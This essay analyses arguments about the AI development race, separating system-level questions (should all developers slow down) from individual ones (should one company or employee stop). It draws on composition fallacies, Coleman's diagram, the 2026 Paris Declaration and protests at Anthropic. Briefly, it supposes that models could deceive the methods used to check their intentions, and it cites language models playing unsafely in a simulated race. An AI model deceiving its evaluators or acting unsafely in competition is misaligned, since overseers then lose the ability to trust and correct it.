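The closest thing to an international agreement in 2026 was the declaration that France announced on 9 November (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The full text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta.

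Developers that signed the text commit to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to have a way of shutting down models under their control, even during training. These are the clearest promises in the text. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, which could help people in the position of the dismissed researchers' former colleagues.

Other parts of the declaration are much less strict. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with their existing arrangements, so a company that changed nothing could argue that it had complied. On warnings about serious incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties and does not limit the speed of development.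 *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

The declaration could still make a later agreement easier, since companies that share test results and report accidents in a common format can check each other with less effort. But it doesn't yet give OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to slow down. Neither could be sure that the other would follow, and Google, Meta and the Chinese developers haven't even promised to disclose their risks under the declaration.

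## Which arguments fail because they mix the two levels?

Whether all AI developers should slow down together is a system-level question, separate from the individual-level question of whether one developer should slow down alone. An answer to one settles the other only with a further premise, which people often leave unstated. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both say that AI developers should slow down together, yet neither has stopped alone for long. Without a further premise, this doesn't show that they are hypocritical, as some critics claim, or that a single company has no choice, as some defenders claim.

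### Parts and wholes

The fallacy of composition is assuming that a whole has some property because its parts do. Every part of a lorry may be light enough to lift, but the lorry isn't. The fallacy of division is the reverse, assuming that the parts have some property because the whole does. A jury can be undecided because its jurors disagree, even though each of them is certain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the fallacies of composition and division as mistakes about which properties carry over between parts and wholes. Some properties do carry over. For example, a lorry made only of steel parts is a steel lorry. So pointing out that an argument moves from parts to whole doesn't refute it. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, the argumentation scholars van Eemeren and Grootendorst accept an argument if it is valid or becomes valid once its unexpressed premises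 are stated. In practice, this means writing down the missing premise and checking whether it is true.

The fallacy of division can be hard to notice in statistics. One version, the ecological fallacy, is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to compare foreign birth with illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9 percent of immigrants were illiterate, against 3.1 percent of people born in the United States, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive but weak, at +0.118. Yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The correlation was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across nine larger regions.

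The sign of the correlation can change if immigrants settle mostly where other people read well. Suppose a northern state has 200 immigrants among 1,000 people and a southern state has 20 among 1,000. In both, 10 percent of immigrants can't read. Among everyone else, 1 percent can't read in the north and 5 percent can't in the south. Illiteracy is then 2.8 percent in the north and 5.1 percent in the south, even though immigrants are less likely to be able to read in both states. Robinson concluded that researchers can't substitute correlations between groups for correlations between people.

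People could easily make this mistake about AI companies. If the companies whose staff worry most about extinction also released the most capable models, that wouldn't show that worried employees push for faster releases. Those employees might argue for delay at every company, and might have chosen to work where they thought the danger was greatest.

### Coleman's diagram

In 1986 the sociologist James Coleman introduced a diagram, often called Coleman's boat because of its shape, that helps to locate missing premises. Its four points are a social condition (A), the situation and motives of the people who have to choose (B), what they do (C), and the social outcome (D). Arrows run from A down to B, across to C and back up to D. There is often another arrow straight from A to D for the connection that needs explaining, such as "close races shorten safety tests".

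Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, attaches a question to each of the three lower arrows. Coleman's favourite example was Max Weber's theory that Protestantism helped to create capitalism:

| Arrow | Question | Weber's theory | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | How does the condition affect the people choosing? | Protestant doctrine gives believers certain values. | A rival's coming launch makes executives expect to lose customers. |
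| B to C | How does their behaviour change? | Believers with those values approach business differently. | Each executive moves a launch forward and cuts testing. |
| C to D | How does their behaviour produce the outcome? | Their conduct helps to bring about a capitalist economy. | Tests across the industry get shorter, and more dangerous models reach the public. |

Coleman complained that Weber had almost nothing to say about the last arrow, which runs from individual actions to the social outcome. Ylikoski stresses that it is only in exceptional cases that individual choices simply add up. Suppose five AI developers share a flaw in their models, and each runs a test that would reveal it and publishes the result. Four of them can drop the test without causing harm, because the fifth still warns everyone. If the fifth drops it too, nobody finds the flaw.

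The actors in the diagram can be people, companies or states, so it applies to a race between governments as well as to an argument inside one firm. But filling in the four points doesn't show that any of the arrows represents a real link. *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram* (2026) makes the related point that the diagram isn't itself a theory or an explanation.

### From the system to the person

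The most common mistakes in arguments about AI each involve skipping at least one of these arrows or assuming something false about it. Adding the missing premise would make each argument valid, but that premise is often false.

| Argument | Missing premise | A version that holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone should stop, so I should stop alone. | Stopping alone also helps, or is right whatever it achieves. | Everyone should stop, so I should support a rule that makes everyone stop. |
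| The outcome is bad, so the people are bad. | Only bad people produce bad outcomes. | They knew the danger and could easily have avoided adding to it, so they are to blame. |
| Competition explains the race, so no one could act otherwise. | Competition leaves each company only one option. | Competition explains the race, so most companies will probably race until their incentives change. |
| My leaving changes nothing, so a general refusal would change nothing. | The company would never run out of replacements. | My leaving changes nothing, so I need some other reason to leave. |
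| Our staff are careful, so the industry will be safe. | Careful staff make a company safe, and other companies become as safe. | Our staff are careful, so our own models are probably safer than they would otherwise be. |
| We are better than our rivals, so the world is better for our existence. | We don't add more danger by competing than we remove. | We remove more danger than we add, so the world is better for our existence. |

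When a whole football crowd is standing, everyone would see just as well if they all sat down, but a spectator who sits down alone sees nothing. A developer that stops alone may be in a similar position. The argument "Everyone should stop, so I should stop alone" assumes that stopping is better even if others continue. That is false in a trust dilemma, where pausing while a rival races is worse than racing too. But in the most dangerous version of the small race game, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the conclusion is good advice.

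Requests to companies and governments often mix the case for restricting the whole industry with the case for one company acting alone. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) says the main request of the protest at Anthropic's stock market debut was for the government to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI, "and/or for labs to stop doing it voluntarily". The case for a ban rests on how dangerous the whole industry is, while the case for one company stopping voluntarily also depends on how its rivals would respond. Raemon thinks OpenAI would be less committed to RSI if Anthropic were less committed, but this is only an impression.

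The protesters described in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) mostly avoided the mistake of judging people by the outcome. Tadepalli thinks they were, if anything, too friendly. Tadepalli quotes one critic, Hu, who said of Anthropic's staff that "their individual moral character is really good" but that well-meaning people have often done harm because of their position. Tadepalli still wants protesters to criticise the company more forcefully, and expects sympathetic employees to understand.

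His evidence is the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California, which he helped to organise. Most of the students he talked to liked their own advisers and worried about hurting that relationship. The organisers explained that the strike was "not a personal problem, but a collective issue", and the professors he spoke to accepted this. The comparison works well for blame but less well for remedies, because a university can end a strike by changing its own behaviour, while Anthropic can't ban RSI at OpenAI or Google. Nor does the comparison show that everyone at Anthropic is blameless, since that depends on what each person knew and could have done.

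Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, says AI leaders excuse themselves by claiming that they "can't stop the train". The train could mean the whole industry, which no company can stop, or the company's own work, which its leaders can at least slow, as Anthropic's did when they delayed pretraining their next model. An executive who gives evidence about the industry hasn't yet shown that their own company can't stop.

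Competition can also explain a pattern well without determining what each company does. Suppose that 30 percent of companies without a close rival cut their safety tests short, and that having a close rival raises this share to 80 percent. Competition would explain most of the cuts among companies with close rivals, but one in five of those companies would still finish their tests under the same pressure.

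### From the person to the system

Employees who tell themselves that "it's happening anyway" are often right that their own resignation wouldn't stop it, but a company that can replace any one researcher may be unable to replace hundreds at once.

Raemon writes that Anthropic's employees are very aware of how hard they work on safety and how much they give up for it, so they feel that critics generalize too much about them. But Raemon's main charge is that the company is reckless and makes other developers more reckless too. Someone can spend sixty hours a week making a model safer, and the model's release can still prompt a rival to hurry. Describing that person's work doesn't rebut a complaint about how individual actions combine to produce a system-level outcome, which is the last arrow in Coleman's diagram.

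Amodei argues that one careful company can make the industry safe through a "race to the top", in which other companies copy it. Suppose five developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 23 percent. If one developer reduces its own risk to 1 percent, that chance falls only to 19 percent. If the other four do the same, it falls to 5 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the copying, and the companies' record of copying was mixed in autumn 2026.

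Even if every company copies the best one, their methods still have to be good enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Five diligent companies might all use the same method to check a model's intentions, and that method might stop working once models are capable enough to deceive it. Their failures would then not be independent, and the 5 percent figure would be far too low.

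"We are better than our rivals" compares companies, while "the world is better for our existence" compares the world as it is with one in which the company was never founded. The most careful driver in an illegal street race may still make the street more dangerous by joining. CA23's post on Anthropic's strategy lists arguments in its favour before criticising it, including one of each kind. CA23 thinks Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday use than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Only the second claim is directly about Anthropic's effect on the rest of the industry.

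Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because of doubts about this difference. The letter lists several ways in which the company may have made things worse:

- It pushed the frontier forward itself.
- It helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output.
- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on RSI.
- Its hostile view of its competitors and of China made cooperation harder.

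Critics can skip the same comparison. "Anthropic sped up the race, so the world is worse for its existence" leaves out whatever the company did to reduce the danger and what its founders and staff would have done instead. Some of them might have gone on building frontier models at OpenAI. Zarkesh does credit Anthropic with useful alignment research and work on regulation, but still finds its overall effect hard to justify. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so both conclusions rest on guesses about how its rivals would have behaved.

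A company can also pass both comparisons and still not be good enough. Mowshowitz describes such a company as "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". If the chance of catastrophe would be 30 percent without a company and is 25 percent with it, the company has done a lot of good, but the situation is still terrible.

### Two people answering different questions

Suppose Maya, a researcher at a frontier developer, tells her friend Tom that she can't keep building something that might kill everyone and is thinking of resigning. Tom, who drafts legislation, answers that resigning would achieve nothing, because the company would replace her and its rivals would carry on. He says what matters is a law that binds them all. Maya thinks Tom is telling her to feel fine about her job, and says that people in every harmful industry have used this excuse. Tom tells her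 he thinks she cares more about having a clear conscience than about results.

Maya was asking what she should do, while Tom was talking about what rule everyone needs. Their conversation could have gone much better if they had said which level they meant. Maya might say, "Speaking only for myself, I don't want to do this work, even if my leaving doesn't slow anyone down." Tom might reply, "That's a good reason for you to leave. I think the industry as a whole needs a law, whether or not you resign."

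They now agree on almost everything they were arguing about. They may still disagree about whether Maya would do more to get the law passed by resigning publicly or by arguing for it inside the company. That question connects the two levels, and they can look for evidence on it, for example by asking legislators what has persuaded them in the past.

The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Tadepalli quotes, reported a similar case in the New York Times on 18 November. Some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if OpenAI might not, and Amodei rejected the idea. As Sun summarised it, the company reasoned that it must keep winning to keep the world safe, and that competitors wouldn't stop even if Anthropic did.

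The employees asked about one company, and the answer they got was about the others. That answer is relevant, but it counts against stopping only if one company would do little good by stopping alone, which the employees may not have believed. It also concerns stopping completely and applies much less to slowing down. Amodei said that the company could pace itself without hurting its position, and he announced the delay in pretraining twelve days after the article appeared.

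At the protest on 19 November, the day after Sun's article appeared, one speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then quickly took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant RSI. Tadepalli thinks the correction spoiled a powerful moment, and it probably did. But the speaker had a good reason to make it, because shutting down Anthropic would leave OpenAI and Google free to keep building the same kind of AI.

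### Advice for a company and advice for its staff

CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published on 29 November 2026, separates these questions more carefully than most criticism of the company. CA23 thinks Anthropic's plan is to race, pause for alignment research, then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would decisively change the world's situation. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed and makes separate suggestions to Anthropic "as an organization" and to its employees "as individuals".

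The separation makes sense because the company and its employees have different options. If CA23 is right, Anthropic's leaders can choose another strategy, such as pausing earlier. An engineer who fully agrees with the criticism can't make that choice, and can only argue for a change, move to another team, or leave.

The best advice for employees also depends on how the company responds to the advice it gets. If Anthropic adopted a better strategy, a worried engineer would have less reason to leave. Good advice to the engineer might therefore be conditional, such as to stay for six months and argue for a particular change, then leave if the company hasn't made it.

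Advice that is right for one person can be wrong if many people follow it. It might be right for one safety researcher to leave for an independent evaluator, but disastrous if every safety researcher who read the same advice left in the same month. An adviser with many readers has to consider what happens if a lot of them act on the advice, while each reader can usually take the others' decisions as given.

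CA23 offers both sets of suggestions to improve Anthropic's expected impact on the world. This shared aim makes it easier to compare what the company and its staff could each achieve, but it leaves out reasons that apply only to individuals. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, might refuse a job in weapons research because of his convictions, even if accepting it would slow the research down. An employee with similar convictions might reject the advice to stay without disputing any of CA23's predictions.

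### What if each level makes the other?

A sceptic might say that sorting arguments by level is artificial, because individuals and the system shape each other and there may be no boundary between them. Competition shapes what Amodei decides, but his decisions are also part of the competition that OpenAI faces, and OpenAI's response puts pressure on Anthropic in turn.

Individual decisions and system-level incentives influence each other, but they are still different things. *Microfoundations and meso causation* (2012) describes causal links in both directions between individual actors and "meso" factors, social conditions between the individual and society as a whole, such as organisations. Every driver in a traffic jam helps to cause it, yet a driver who arrives at 8:15 faces a jam that other people have already made. Ylikoski notes that any social condition at point A in Coleman's diagram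 can be the outcome, at point D, of an earlier condition. For example, OpenAI's release in March can be part of Anthropic's situation in April, and Anthropic's response can be part of OpenAI's situation in May.

The objection applies to some careless explanations. If "the race" only means that several companies are hurrying, then saying that they hurry because of the race explains nothing. Ylikoski also doubts that the link from A to B is always straightforwardly causal, as Coleman seems to have assumed. To avoid circularity, an explanation has to describe the conditions without including the choices it is meant to explain. "Anthropic moved its launch forward because OpenAI had announced one for Tuesday" meets this requirement, and it could be false.

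We can also separate the levels by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Coleman illustrated his idea with a simulation game, and *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) explains that each role in the game defines the player's interests or goals. A researcher can give the same players new roles, or give the same roles to new players, and see which change affects the result. Pham and colleagues changed the players by putting different language models into the same AI race, and they got very different rates of unsafe play.

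What the sceptic can fairly reject is any attempt to divide an outcome into fixed shares, such as 60 percent incentives and 40 percent decisions. Suppose safety tests last for these numbers of weeks:

| | Close rivals | No close rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careless chief executive | 1 | 4 |
| Careful chief executive | 3 | 12 |

Replacing a careless chief executive with a careful one adds two weeks of testing if the company has close rivals and eight if it doesn't, so how much individual decisions matter depends on the system. We can still say what each change would do from a given starting point. At a company with a careless chief executive and close rivals, a careful replacement would add two weeks, less competition would add three, and both together would add eleven.
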